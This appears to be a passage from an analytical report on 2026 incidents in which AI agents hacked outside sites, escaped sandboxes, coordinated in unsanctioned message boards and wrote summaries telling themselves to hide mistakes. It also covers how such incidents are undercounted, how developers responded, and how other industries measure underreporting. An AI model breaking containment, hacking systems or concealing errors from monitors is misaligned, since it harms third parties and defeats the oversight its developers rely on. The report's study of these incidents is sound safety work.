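OpenAI invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, to examine the Hugging Face incident. Nolan reports that OpenAI set the terms and restricted the review to roughly the week around the breach. This excluded a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after that week. Such a review can establish in some detail what happened that week, but it provides little evidence of how often such incidents happen.

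The best independent evidence of undercounting comes from Transluce, a lab that studies how to oversee AI. For *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) searched the public records of a service that scans web addresses for security problems. Agents had been using the service to reach pages they couldn't open directly. The researchers found about 30,000 scans from November 2025 to September 2026 that may have come from agents.

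Before this report, the earliest known activity by groups of agents dated from May 2026. The scans found earlier activity on March 6, when an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics tried increasingly elaborate ways of getting them. There is weaker evidence of similar activity in November 2025, though the researchers are less confident that the same agents were involved. The March evidence suggests that this sort of behaviour went on for about two months before the first publicly known case, or about six months if the November evidence is right.

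The scans also revealed attempts to break into three public data sources: the University of New Mexico's digital library, the education site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Earlier reports had shown that agents visited these sites but not that they had tried to hack them. Cable and colleagues saw only a few attempts and no sign that any succeeded, but they could not rule out success because some scans are private and the agents may have used other services. They link two of the three attempts to the group of agents behind the wiki posts.

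A week later, in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026), the same lab added records from a Portuguese web archive and found two more failed attempts, one against a US Department of Education site and the other against Canada's national library and archives. OpenAI's review had meanwhile found activity involving two other federal bodies, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. When Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* compared the cases, OpenAI was still investigating the one at the Department of Education. Either search alone would have given the public a shorter list, and there is little reason to think the two together found everything.

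Most of this evidence concerns OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Anthropic. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* also includes posts by volunteers about other developers' models. An October post describes MiniMax, GLM and Grok models trying to get past bot checks during public benchmark runs, with no evidence that they succeeded. Anyone with access to a model can run a public benchmark, so the developer may have no record of what its model did.

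### Counts with and without a denominator

Manifold Security, which sells AI security, has compiled a ledger of incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators hadn't intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that, as of October 30, the ledger contained 59 publicly reported incidents that took place between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from the first action in an incident to its disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures included a full account of the root cause, and 12% included the exact model and version.

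Manifold has a commercial interest in the subject. Its ledger contains only incidents that became public, so the true median delay is probably longer than 70 days. A ledger that stops at October 30 can include an incident from September 1 only if somebody disclosed it within 59 days, so slower disclosures of recent incidents are missing. Incidents that nobody ever discloses are missing too. If there were 60 of those alongside the 59 in the ledger, the median incident would be one that was never disclosed. The latest months in any such ledger also look safer than they were, at least until the slower disclosures arrive.

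Manifold's ledger lists 59 incidents, while the California allegation involves 80 or more cases at OpenAI. The two almost certainly use different definitions, and a broad reading of "lost control" could account for much of the gap. If the definitions were the same, more than a quarter of OpenAI's cases would be missing from the public record, even if all 59 incidents belonged to OpenAI. Some of the 59 surely belong to other companies, which would make the missing share larger.

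Neither number is a rate, because neither comes with a measure of exposure. OpenAI likewise warned that its own six reports describe individual instances and should not be taken as evidence of how often its models misbehave, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published both a count of incidents and the number of runs in which it looked for them. Between July 25 and 28, it ran agents built on Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and deliberately gave them internet access. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In one case, they created fake identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

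Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 4.5% to 14%, assuming the runs were independent. Counting actions instead gives about 16 per 100 runs. Readers can choose between these figures because AISI reported the number of runs as well as the number of incidents.

Anthropic's audit covered 141,006 evaluation runs, according to TNW. If each of the three break-ins that Anthropic first reported happened in a single run, that is about one in 47,000, whereas AISI saw unsanctioned actions in about one run in 12. The rates differ by a factor of nearly 4,000, but this gap doesn't measure a difference in how dangerous the agents were. AISI's agents all had internet access, which most of Anthropic's presumably lacked. An unsanctioned action is also a much broader category than a break-in. And people can read 122 transcripts closely, while a search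 through 141,006 is likely to miss more. The two rates alone can't show how much each difference contributes to the gap.

OpenAI has released one pair of rates that is easier to compare. Its models summarise their work so that they can continue long tasks, and some summaries contained instructions to hide mistakes or other bad behaviour. Mediafax reports that OpenAI found such instructions in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol, but in 0.27% while training its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Weaker detection could explain part of this eightfold fall, since OpenAI's evaluations found that Astra's written reasoning reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour. But a monitor can read the summaries directly, so much of the improvement may well be real.

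### What a count of press reports measures

Public databases of AI incidents, such as the AI Incident Database, rely heavily on news reports. An incident reaches them only if somebody finds it, somebody tells a journalist or publishes it, and an editor considers it worth covering. The chance of each step depends on how interested people are in AI incidents at the time.

Suppose 100 incidents happen every month. People find and disclose ten of them, and newspapers cover half of those, so the database gains five entries. Then one incident becomes famous. Researchers search twice as hard and disclose 20 incidents a month, and newspapers now cover all of them. The database gains 20 entries a month, four times as many as before, although the number of incidents hasn't changed.

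Something like this probably happened in 2026. Every case in the table began between April and July, but five of the seven became public in September or October. A database that counted them by publication date would show a sharp rise in the autumn. Counting them by when they occurred would put the peak in early summer, but recent months would look quiet because their incidents hadn't become public yet. The wiki posts had been on a public website since May, and researchers found them about five weeks after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face gave people a reason to look.

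Press counts of incidents can also fall because reporters lose interest. Reporters who cover the first group of agents to take over a wiki may ignore the tenth, so if such incidents become common, press reports could decline while the true rate rises. Coverage also varies between companies. A break-in by OpenAI's agents will attract more reporters than a less famous model's failure to pass a bot check, so comparing developers by press reports would partly rank them by fame.

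Published counts differ even for a single well-covered incident. Nolan and TNW reported more than 15,000 wiki edits, SiliconANGLE reported roughly 17,000 posts, and the researchers' own site gave a figure of about 18,000. Some posts cannot be recovered because the wikis did not save very short edits and moderators deleted some pages.

Automatic records are less sensitive to public interest. The scanning service that Cable and colleagues searched had stored its scans since November 2025, long before anyone was looking for rogue agents in them, so the researchers could apply the same search to every month's scans. But those records cover only agents that used that service, and the number of scans could fall just because the agents had found another way onto the web.

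## What have AI developers done after incidents?

OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the incidents that became public in 2026, and both companies changed how they worked in the second half of the year. The table lists responses with at least a rough published date and size.

| Response | When | Known size |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI lets outside researchers study the Hugging Face breach | July 29 to August 16 | Three people on site, for six days in total |
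| OpenAI moves engineers to security work | August | About a quarter of the engineers responsible for production systems |
| Anthropic suspends some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training | By August 31 | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | 11 days |
| OpenAI shelves its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September | One planned release |
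| Anthropic postpones the first training of a new model | By late October | More than a month |
| OpenAI raises its rewards for reports of security flaws | Early November | More than four times as much for critical flaws, up to $172,000 |
| OpenAI gives outside evaluators access to its internal systems | November | Four organisations |

The only sum of money in the table is a reward for people who find flaws. The other entries are delay, staff time or access. Developers give something up in these cases too, since an engineer who moves to security stops building products, but the entries can't be added into a total.

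### Pauses and a shelved release

In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and restarted 11 days later, on October 1, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause therefore began on September 20. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to September 2, which is probably a misprint.

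Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted research environments, and some succeeded. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in OpenAI's own services, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed what they had found and barred internet access during frontier model training. It said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hidden from its monitors. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, so OpenAI's own search may have been incomplete.

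Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the restart on October 23, which was 22 days after it happened. Until then, most outsiders presumably thought that training was still on hold, so OpenAI faced little outside pressure over whether its repairs were good enough.

An 11-day pause can be expensive because a company still pays for idle chips. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. That is about $49 million a day, so a company of that size would waste about $54 million if it left a tenth of its computing power idle for 11 days. OpenAI may have found other uses for its chips, in which case the main effect of the pause was delay.

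Anthropic's suspensions followed its discovery that Claude models had broken into outside systems during security tests. It said at the end of August that it had paused the higher-risk training for several weeks, which suggests that this training has restarted. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic separately postponed the first training of a new model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft of its technology. This is also safety investment, but the article doesn't link it to an incident.

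The shelved release could be the most expensive item in the table, because a developer can't sell a model it doesn't release. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions OpenAI's explanation that the new Astra model went beyond the scope of its tasks.

### Engineers and outside evaluators

The staff move at OpenAI is less certain. Mediafax, relaying a Reuters investigation, attributes the figure of a quarter to one source, and without the team's size we can't tell how many people moved. They were moved to improve OpenAI's security infrastructure, which could mean protecting the company from spies rather than the public from its agents. Five people told Reuters that employees' security concerns had reached OpenAI's executives and board. Some were about staff having too much access to internal documents, and others were about software tools that nobody had checked thoroughly.

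OpenAI has also promised more monitoring. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the company on "investing significantly more" to intervene sooner when its models misbehave. The quoted promise includes no amount, so nobody can check it against a budget.

The terms of outsiders' access are better documented. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a visit to OpenAI that was planned for two days. OpenAI invited the researchers back twice, the second time to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they had pointed out gaps. They eventually had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment, but it accepted free computing credits and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth.

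OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the terms. It allowed METR to print only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning; METR's private report had more than 100. METR says that no redaction removed anything important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. METR also says its researchers worried that the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their editing decisions, although they stand by the findings.

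METR's August investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes. The researchers could establish what the agents had done, but not whether OpenAI was spending enough to prevent it from happening again.

The November agreements go further. According to ITPro, METR will assess both alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish its findings. If the evaluators get the access OpenAI describes, including source code and monitoring systems, they should be able to judge some of the repairs as well as the failures.

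### Event, discovery or news?

Responses made between discovery and disclosure are the best evidence that a developer learned from the incident itself, but in the Hugging Face case there was almost no time between the two. OpenAI discovered its own part in the breach on July 20 and announced it on July 21. METR's researchers arrived eight days later and the engineers moved in August, so either the incident or its disclosure could have prompted these steps. Anthropic's discovery and disclosure were only about a week apart, so even an exact date for its suspensions probably wouldn't show which of the two prompted them.

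Several government steps came after the August changes and could have caused them only if managers saw the steps coming. California's attorney general opened a formal investigation in September and sent OpenAI a subpoena later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the government and AI companies, dates from September 29. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, sent Anthropic a formal demand for information in October. The press, worried customers and Hugging Face itself could all have applied pressure by August.

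The September pause is better evidence of learning. OpenAI stopped training on about the day of the incident and announced the pause around September 25. In the five days between, outsiders couldn't have demanded a pause over this incident. But they already had plenty of other complaints, because Reuters had reported on the wiki posts and OpenAI had just disclosed six more incidents. Managers who expected the latest escape to become public might have stopped training for that reason alone.

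When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it also seems to have learned from a problem, but one it found in internal tests before the public could have used the model. A developer that acts on test results can raise its safety spending without waiting for a real-world incident, as the forecasting view of safety spending predicts.

The later responses look more like reactions to pressure. OpenAI announced plans for another internal search for security flaws, along with the higher rewards, after Reuters asked about its security. The question may have affected the timing of the announcement, though it presumably didn't prompt the whole programme. The agreements with evaluators became public in the same week as California's lawsuit, just over four months after the breach. ITPro writes that political pressure forced OpenAI to act, while OpenAI says only that the assessments "also support" its commitments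 under the White House accord. Such agreements take time to negotiate, so the accord probably had more influence than the lawsuit.

The best opportunity to see whether OpenAI would learn from incidents without outside pressure came earlier. On May 25, OpenAI discovered both the exposed access key case and the file uploads, and it told the public about neither until September. It may have made small repairs at the time, but none of the responses in the table began until after July 20. This suggests that outside pressure prompted those responses more than learning did. Severity could also explain the difference, because breaking into another company is much more serious than failing to download earnings figures.

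Announced responses are also a biased sample, because a developer has good reason to publicise a pause but little reason to mention an incident after which it did nothing. The record of the 2026 incidents has the same problem. It depends on what companies disclosed and what somebody observed, so Lemieux and Abouzeid decline to draw causal conclusions from it.

### Warnings that changed little

OpenAI had three warnings before the breach and did not properly follow up on any of them. After the third, on July 5, it took the affected system offline for two days. METR's chronology shows that on July 8, the day after testing resumed, an agent set up the message board that others would use to plan the attack. More than 50 agents joined within hours and sent over a thousand messages. Any changes OpenAI made during those two days did not stop agents from communicating in ways they weren't supposed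 to.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. If OpenAI missed them, internal reporting failed, and the information never reached anyone who could have paid for a better safeguard. If OpenAI ignored them, the people who could have paid knew and decided that the risk didn't justify the cost, which would be fairly direct evidence against the claim that known incidents lead to safety spending.

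OpenAI's account supports the first explanation, because the company says the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood the messages between agents. That explanation is also more flattering to OpenAI. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and went ahead despite evidence of inadequate safeguards, but no court has tested these allegations. The employees' security warnings may be a clearer case of leaders knowing about a problem, because those warnings reached the board. It isn't clear how long the board had had them when OpenAI moved its engineers in August.

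Under either explanation, whether there was a victim seems to have mattered more than the number of warnings. OpenAI had observed agents communicating without permission at least three times before July 11, but it made its large changes after those agents had attacked a company that could complain.

### Other reasons to spend more

More capable models would justify more caution even if no incident had happened. The delay to Anthropic's new model fits this explanation well, since a better model is more attractive to thieves. OpenAI also said it ran its November search because models are becoming more capable and defenders need to use AI to find flaws before attackers do.

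Capability explains the details of the September repairs less well. A developer worried about powerful models in general might have hired more safety researchers or postponed a release. OpenAI cut off internet access during training after a model in its research environment had reached the internet. This close match suggests that the incident at least affected what OpenAI paid for. It doesn't prove that the total budget rose, because OpenAI could have taken the money from other safety work. A company responding only to bad publicity would also fix the publicized fault first.

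Plans to sell shares could encourage or discourage investment in safety. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its share prospectus on June 1 (Anthropic, 2026), several weeks before it discovered its break-ins, so it already had a reason to avoid scandal. It also had a reason to avoid delays, because it tells investors that it needs increasingly capable models to attract customers and that stronger safeguards can slow it down. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* notes that the first of the 88 risks listed in the public version is that Anthropic's models have behaved in unintended or misaligned ways and may do so again.

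The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, nevertheless finds that the prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. If he is right, Anthropic doesn't seem to believe expensive precautions impress investors, so the share sale is a weak explanation for the suspensions. Investors might still welcome precautions that reduce the risk of a lawsuit.

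Competitors' decisions matter too. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their break-ins nine days apart, and both are giving evaluators access. But Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a commitment to host embedded evaluators, not to slow down unless the rest of the industry does. The earlier formula would predict this when a race makes delay expensive, because giving a few researchers access loses few sales, while a long pause could lose many.

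Customers seem to have applied little pressure. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for July to September at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous three months, even though the company disclosed its break-ins at the end of July. He considers this growth slow by Anthropic's standards and attributes that to customers' dislike of some of its models, a strong rival product and possibly the season. Growth might have been higher without the break-ins, but these figures make a large loss of customers unlikely.

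### Commitments that went the other way

Some safety commitments weakened in 2026. On February 24, Anthropic published version 3.0 of the policy that sets out what it will do as its models become more dangerous. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentator's essay, reports that the new version removed the company's commitment to pause. The new version replaced that commitment with safety goals that Anthropic calls nonbinding, along with regular risk reports and outside review in certain cases.

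The essay describes a gradual loosening that investors did nothing to stop. SaferAI, an organisation that grades developers' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 after an earlier revision in October 2024, and to 1.7 a year later. Anthropic's valuation rose by more than $900 billion after the first downgrade. This suggests that a poor grade did Anthropic little harm, but it doesn't show that investors disliked safety, because they were mostly buying fast-growing revenue.

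Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment in February is hard to use as evidence against the claim, because few people then knew of any agents breaking out of their tests, and Anthropic's own earliest known break-in came in April. If low incident counts make developers less careful, we would expect roughly this decision. But the count was already too low, because OpenAI's models had been uploading files to the internet since October 2025 and nobody found out until May.

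Anthropic then suspended some of its training in the summer, even though its old commitment no longer required it to. A broken or deleted promise is therefore a poor guide to what a developer will do after an incident. But a developer can also easily end a voluntary pause. OpenAI, as quoted by Lemieux and Abouzeid, has said it doubts the industry can "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". It paused training for less than two weeks in September and has told the public little about how it decided the new safeguards were sufficient.

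### The missing budgets

No AI developer appears to publish its safety spending over time, so outsiders can't tell whether developers' 2026 responses to incidents increased total safety spending or just moved money between kinds of safety work.

Anthropic's prospectus is the most likely place to find a figure for safety spending, because a company selling shares must explain its costs in detail. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the company, a public benefit corporation, must balance shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI. A figure for safety would help investors see how it strikes that balance. The Indian Express' summary lists costs that include computing and infrastructure, but gives no amount for safety.

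Even a perfect figure in the October filing could not have tested the claim, because the detailed results cover the six months to the end of June and Anthropic noticed its break-ins in late July. Mowshowitz expects the next version of the filing to include the third quarter. That would provide one period after the incidents, when revenue, computing costs and the number of staff were all growing quickly.

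Accounts would also miss much of the spending in the table. OpenAI's wage bill may not have changed when it moved production engineers to security, and postponing a training run might even lower a company's reported costs for a quarter. Developers could also report how many people work on preventing and detecting incidents, how much computing power those people use, and how many days of training or sales the company gives up for safety. Each developer would have to keep the same definition of safety work throughout.

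## How much goes unreported in other industries?

Nobody has a good estimate of the share of AI incidents that becomes known, so the known cases of 2026 could be most of them or a small fraction. Medicine and construction have such estimates because researchers there have found ways to count incidents missing from official figures.

### Reading the full records

The most direct way to measure underreporting is to take a random sample of cases, read everything on file about them, and check how many of the incidents appear in the official count. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (HHS OIG, 2012), a study by the US health department's inspector general, began with 780 patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. Nurses and medical coders screened their records for signs of harm, and physicians then read the 420 flagged cases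 and found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient.

The inspectors asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems had recorded each event. The hospitals answered for 293 events, and their systems had recorded 40 of them (14%). Staff had reported only 2 of the 18 most serious events, which ended in death or permanent disability. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the hospitals answered about two years later and may have lost some reports or been unwilling to release them.

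All 189 hospitals that answered had a reporting system, but none of the 34 hospitals whose administrators gave interviews had a list of what staff must report. Administrators thought staff hadn't considered 62% of all the events reportable, often because nobody had made an obvious mistake or because the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but hadn't this time.

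Staff reported every fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 catheter-related events. Some administrators worried that this imbalance pushes resources towards preventing falls and away from problems that develop slowly, such as blood clots. So underreporting can misdirect safety spending even if it doesn't change the total.

The inspector general's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (HHS OIG, 2025) repeated the exercise with patients discharged in 2018. Hospitals had missed 49% of 266 events, and it was unclear whether they had recorded another 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. They had therefore recorded between 35% and 51%, up from 14% in the earlier study. Part of the improvement may have come from a broader count, which included events captured by other surveillance systems, such as reviews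 of medical records. Hospitals were again no more likely to record severe events than temporary ones.

Hospitals often changed nothing after recording an event. In the first study, they recorded 40 of 293 cases of harm, investigated 28 of those 40, and changed a policy after five.

Even fewer events reach a regulator. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 events they had recorded, and that hospitals had reported five of those 15. Some hospitals had misread the rules, and others couldn't tell whether they had reported the event. If hospitals record reportable events about as often as other events, regulators receive reports of only 12% to 17% of the events that hospitals must report. This estimate is rough because the sample included only 15 reportable events.

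The earlier study suggested that the weak point was detection instead. Hospitals had reported 3 of the 35 events that states required them to report. The inspector general, quoted in *Few adverse events reported to state systems*, thought this was mostly because hospitals had never identified the rest. Hospitals that improve their detection may still not report what they find to regulators.

### Matching two lists

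Reading full records is slow, and many workplaces don't have them. Researchers can instead compare two incomplete lists, a method called capture-recapture because biologists first used it to count animals.

Suppose a warehouse's first-aid book lists 60 injuries and its insurer lists 40, with 24 injuries on both lists. The book contains 24 of the insurer's 40, or 60%. If it also contains 60% of the injuries that the insurer missed, its 60 entries are 60% of the total, and the total must be 100:

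total = (first list × second list) / overlap = (60 × 40) / 24 = 100

The two lists together contain 76 different injuries, so 24 are on neither.

This works only if being on one list doesn't make an injury more likely to be on the other. Lists that depend on the same people make underreporting look smaller than it is. Suppose one supervisor fills in both lists and the overlap is 32 instead of 24. The formula now gives a total of 75, with 7 injuries missing from both lists. If there were really 100 injuries, 32 were missing.

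Boden and Ozonoff (2008), in *Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, matched injury records from workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees, with those from a federal survey of employers. The records covered six US states from 1998 to 2001, and the study counted only injuries that kept people off work for longer than a few days. The table gives their estimates of the percentage of these injuries that each source contained.

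| State | Workers' compensation | Federal survey | At least one of the two | At least one, if the lists are strongly linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 93% | 55% | 96% | 86% |
| West Virginia | 91% | 76% | 97% | 90% |
| Oregon | 77% | 56% | 88% | 68% |
| Wisconsin | 75% | 65% | 92% | 74% |
| New Mexico | 67% | 51% | 84% | 57% |
| Minnesota | 65% | 68% | 87% | 67% |

The first three columns of percentages assume that the lists are independent. The last column assumes that the odds of an injury reaching the compensation system are five times as high if it is also in the survey. Boden and Ozonoff expect some link, because an injury that a worker never mentions to a supervisor will rarely get onto either list. Two lists alone can't show how strong the link is. The last column is therefore a reasonable indication of how bad underreporting could be, and the real figures probably lie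 between those given by the two assumptions.

Reporting also varies enough between states to distort comparisons. The federal survey captures 76% of injuries in West Virginia but only 55% in Washington, so if the two states had identical injury rates, West Virginia's would appear 38% higher. Washington's compensation records are nearly complete, so the reporting probability, q, depends on the data source as well as the state.

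Incentives partly explain why compensation records can be more complete than the survey. Workers lose money if their injuries never reach the compensation system, but they have no financial reason to check whether the survey counted them. Incentives don't explain the results in Minnesota, where the survey is slightly more complete than the compensation records.

There is some evidence that the method works. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* compared two-list estimates of work-related deaths in Norway with the count from four combined registers and found no real difference. But deaths are much harder to overlook than strained backs, so this was an easy test.

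### Why people stay silent

Surveys can find incidents that don't appear in any records, and can ask workers why they didn't report them. *Construction Workers' Reasons for Not Reporting Work-Related Injuries* (Moore, Cigularov and colleagues, 2013) used a confidential questionnaire sent to 614 members of an American union. Of the 135 who replied, 36 (27%) said they had at some point failed to report an injury. The 27% is a share of workers rather than injuries, and one worker may have failed to report several. The 78% who didn't reply may also differ from those who did.

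The most common reason for not reporting, given by 72% of the 36, was that the injury was small. Almost half said that pain was a natural part of the job. A quarter feared that contractors wouldn't hire them again if they made a claim. Four kept quiet because they worried that their report would lead to a new safety rule that made the job harder.

Some workers also leave injuries unreported because reporting takes effort. Moore and colleagues cite a study of hotel cleaners in which 43% of those who hadn't reported an injury said it would be too much trouble and 26% said they were afraid. *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses* found that underreporting was 56% more common among nurses who had only a vague idea of the reporting procedure or none, after adjusting for other factors. Safety training made no clear difference.

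People also stop reporting when they doubt that anyone will act on their reports. *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms* mentions an American study in which workers said they didn't report because managers had failed to respond to earlier reports. If this is common, a company that ignores incidents will soon receive fewer reports, and its managers may take the decline as evidence that they were right to ignore the incidents.

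Workers in insecure jobs have more to fear from reporting injuries. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* matched two lists and estimated that 22.6% of injuries to workers in precarious jobs went unreported, compared with 15% in standard jobs. Punishment also discourages reporting. Among American union carpenters, reporting was half as common where employers disciplined workers for getting injured, according to EHS Today's *Union Carpenters*.

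Doctors have less to lose by reporting a drug's side effects, yet they report very few. Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review, *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, covers 37 studies from 12 countries. Each compared the reactions researchers found through intensive searching with those that had reached an official reporting system. In the median study, 94% of the reactions had gone unreported. For serious reactions, the median was 80% in some of the general practice studies and 95% in hospitals.

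*Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, a systematic review, finds that estimates vary with the method of measurement even within one field. The 94% figure for drug safety therefore does not show that drug safety is worse than workplace safety, even though the figures for injuries are lower.

### When the company decides

Executives may hide a cyberattack because it is serious, whereas workers who hide a sprained ankle usually think it is trivial. In *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) compared attacks that listed companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell by about 3.6% in the month when a withheld attack was discovered, but by only 0.7% after a disclosed one. They conclude that companies tend to withhold the more severe attacks.

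Investors may also have been punishing the concealment, which would make the withheld attacks look worse than they were. The study can't include attacks that nobody discovered. It estimates that managers disclose an attack once investors think the chance of one is about 40%, but that figure depends on a model of how managers behave. It is still plausible that suspicion leads to disclosure, because an executive gains little by hiding something that investors already suspect.

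The hospital studies did not find that underreporting was limited to trivial incidents, and in cybersecurity, serious incidents may go unreported more often than trivial ones.

### Can the worst sites look safest?

A workplace's safety climate is its employees' shared sense of how seriously the organisation takes safety. Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti studied 37 construction companies. According to Moore and colleagues, the study compared the injury logs that federal rules require companies to keep with the injuries reported to an insurance programme for the site. *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms* reports that companies with a poor safety climate left 81% of eligible injuries out of their logs, while those with a good one left out 47%.

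So the poor companies recorded 19% of their injuries and the good ones 53%. If a poor company had 20 injuries per 100 workers and a good one had 10, the poor one would record about four and the good one about five, so the company with twice as many injuries would look safer. A poor company's official record would look worse only if its injury rate were more than about 2.8 times the good company's.

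Somebody had already told the insurer about the injuries missing from these logs, so the companies could presumably have learned from many of them. Anyone relying on the logs, however, could not have reacted to those injuries. *Accident under-reporting and safety climate*, a page from Probst's research group at Washington State University, distinguishes a company's failure to record injuries from workers' failure to tell their employer about them. A poor safety climate could plausibly cause both.

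Later studies mostly agree that underreporting is less common where the safety climate is better. In the study of nurses, underreporting was 23% less common for each standard deviation by which safety climate improved. *Psychosocial safety climate, emotional exhaustion, and work injuries in healthcare workplaces* (2017) compared a survey of 214 hospital employees with the hospital's injury register. Emotional exhaustion was the strongest predictor of underreporting, and the study traced the exhaustion to senior managers who gave little priority to their staff's psychological health. *Organizational Safety Climate and Supervisor Safety Enforcement* (Probst, 2015) found that supervisors' enforcement of safety rules predicted underreporting more consistently than the general safety climate did.

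Much of this evidence comes from employees' accounts, and people who dislike their employer may both rate its safety climate badly and remember more unreported injuries. But the construction study used insurance records and still found a large gap, so the link between a weak climate and poor reporting is fairly convincing. Whether the worst sites look safest depends on how many more injuries they have, since a site with five times the normal rate would probably stand out even if many of its injuries went unreported.

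### What logs change for AI developers

An AI agent's actions usually leave a log whether or not anyone writes a report. This removes some causes of underreporting, such as workers being too tired to file a report or worried about their jobs. Developers can also search old logs again after they learn what to look for, as Anthropic did in July 2026.

The hospitals had detailed records too, and the inspector general found the unreported harm in them. Staff had missed it because they had a narrow idea of harm or had got used to common complications. Staff at AI developers can also misjudge the evidence they have, as OpenAI's staff did with the alerts before the Hugging Face breach.

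A developer could copy the inspector general's method by drawing a random sample of runs and reading them closely. This would work well for common problems. The UK AI Security Institute observed unsanctioned actions in 8.2% of runs, and at that rate a sample of 780 runs would contain about 64 cases. But at the rate of break-ins that Anthropic first reported, roughly one in 47,000 runs, the sample would almost certainly contain none. To find rare incidents, developers would need to screen all their runs automatically and have people read the suspicious ones. They would also need to have people read some of the other runs to find out what the screening misses. Agents that can disable monitoring might not leave a complete log.

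List matching could help where outsiders have their own records. A developer could compare the intrusions in its logs with those that website owners found in theirs, matching them by time and network address. Each side would have to finalize its list before seeing the other's. Otherwise the developer would add the owners' discoveries to its own list, the overlap would grow, and the formula would put the number of missing intrusions close to zero.

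Logs help much less with disclosure than with detection, because a company that finds a serious incident in its logs still has to decide whether to tell anyone. Underreporting of cyberattacks is probably a better guide to that decision than underreporting in hospitals or on building sites.

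## What does an incomplete count say about the risk?

A count that misses most incidents could still show whether things were getting better or worse, as long as it always missed the same share. The studies of hospitals and building sites suggest that the share varies a good deal, and the number of reports depends on it as much as on the danger:

reports = true rate × exposure × q

Suppose an AI developer knew of 5 incidents last year and knows of 15 this year. Incidents may have tripled from 50 to 150 while the developer still found a tenth of them. Or there may have been 50 in both years, and better monitoring raised q, the share found, from 0.1 to 0.3. If the developer ran three times as many tests, the count could have tripled with no change in q or the true rate per test.

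More counting can't separate these explanations, because each year's figure reflects only the product of the three quantities. Statisticians call this an identification problem. A developer can usually get its exposure from its own logs, but it needs separate evidence about q, which it can get by planting violations or closely reading randomly chosen runs.

Incidents too serious to go unreported can help show whether a rise in reports reflects a rise in risk. If serious incidents have increased too, the true rate has probably risen, but if only reports of minor incidents have increased, better reporting is the more likely reason. This comparison works only if there are enough serious incidents to count, and if serious and minor incidents tend to rise and fall together.

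### Spending on the basis of an undercount

In the earlier formula for safety effort, a developer that takes its reports at face value will use q·R in place of R, the number of incidents a year that would happen without any effort. It therefore chooses

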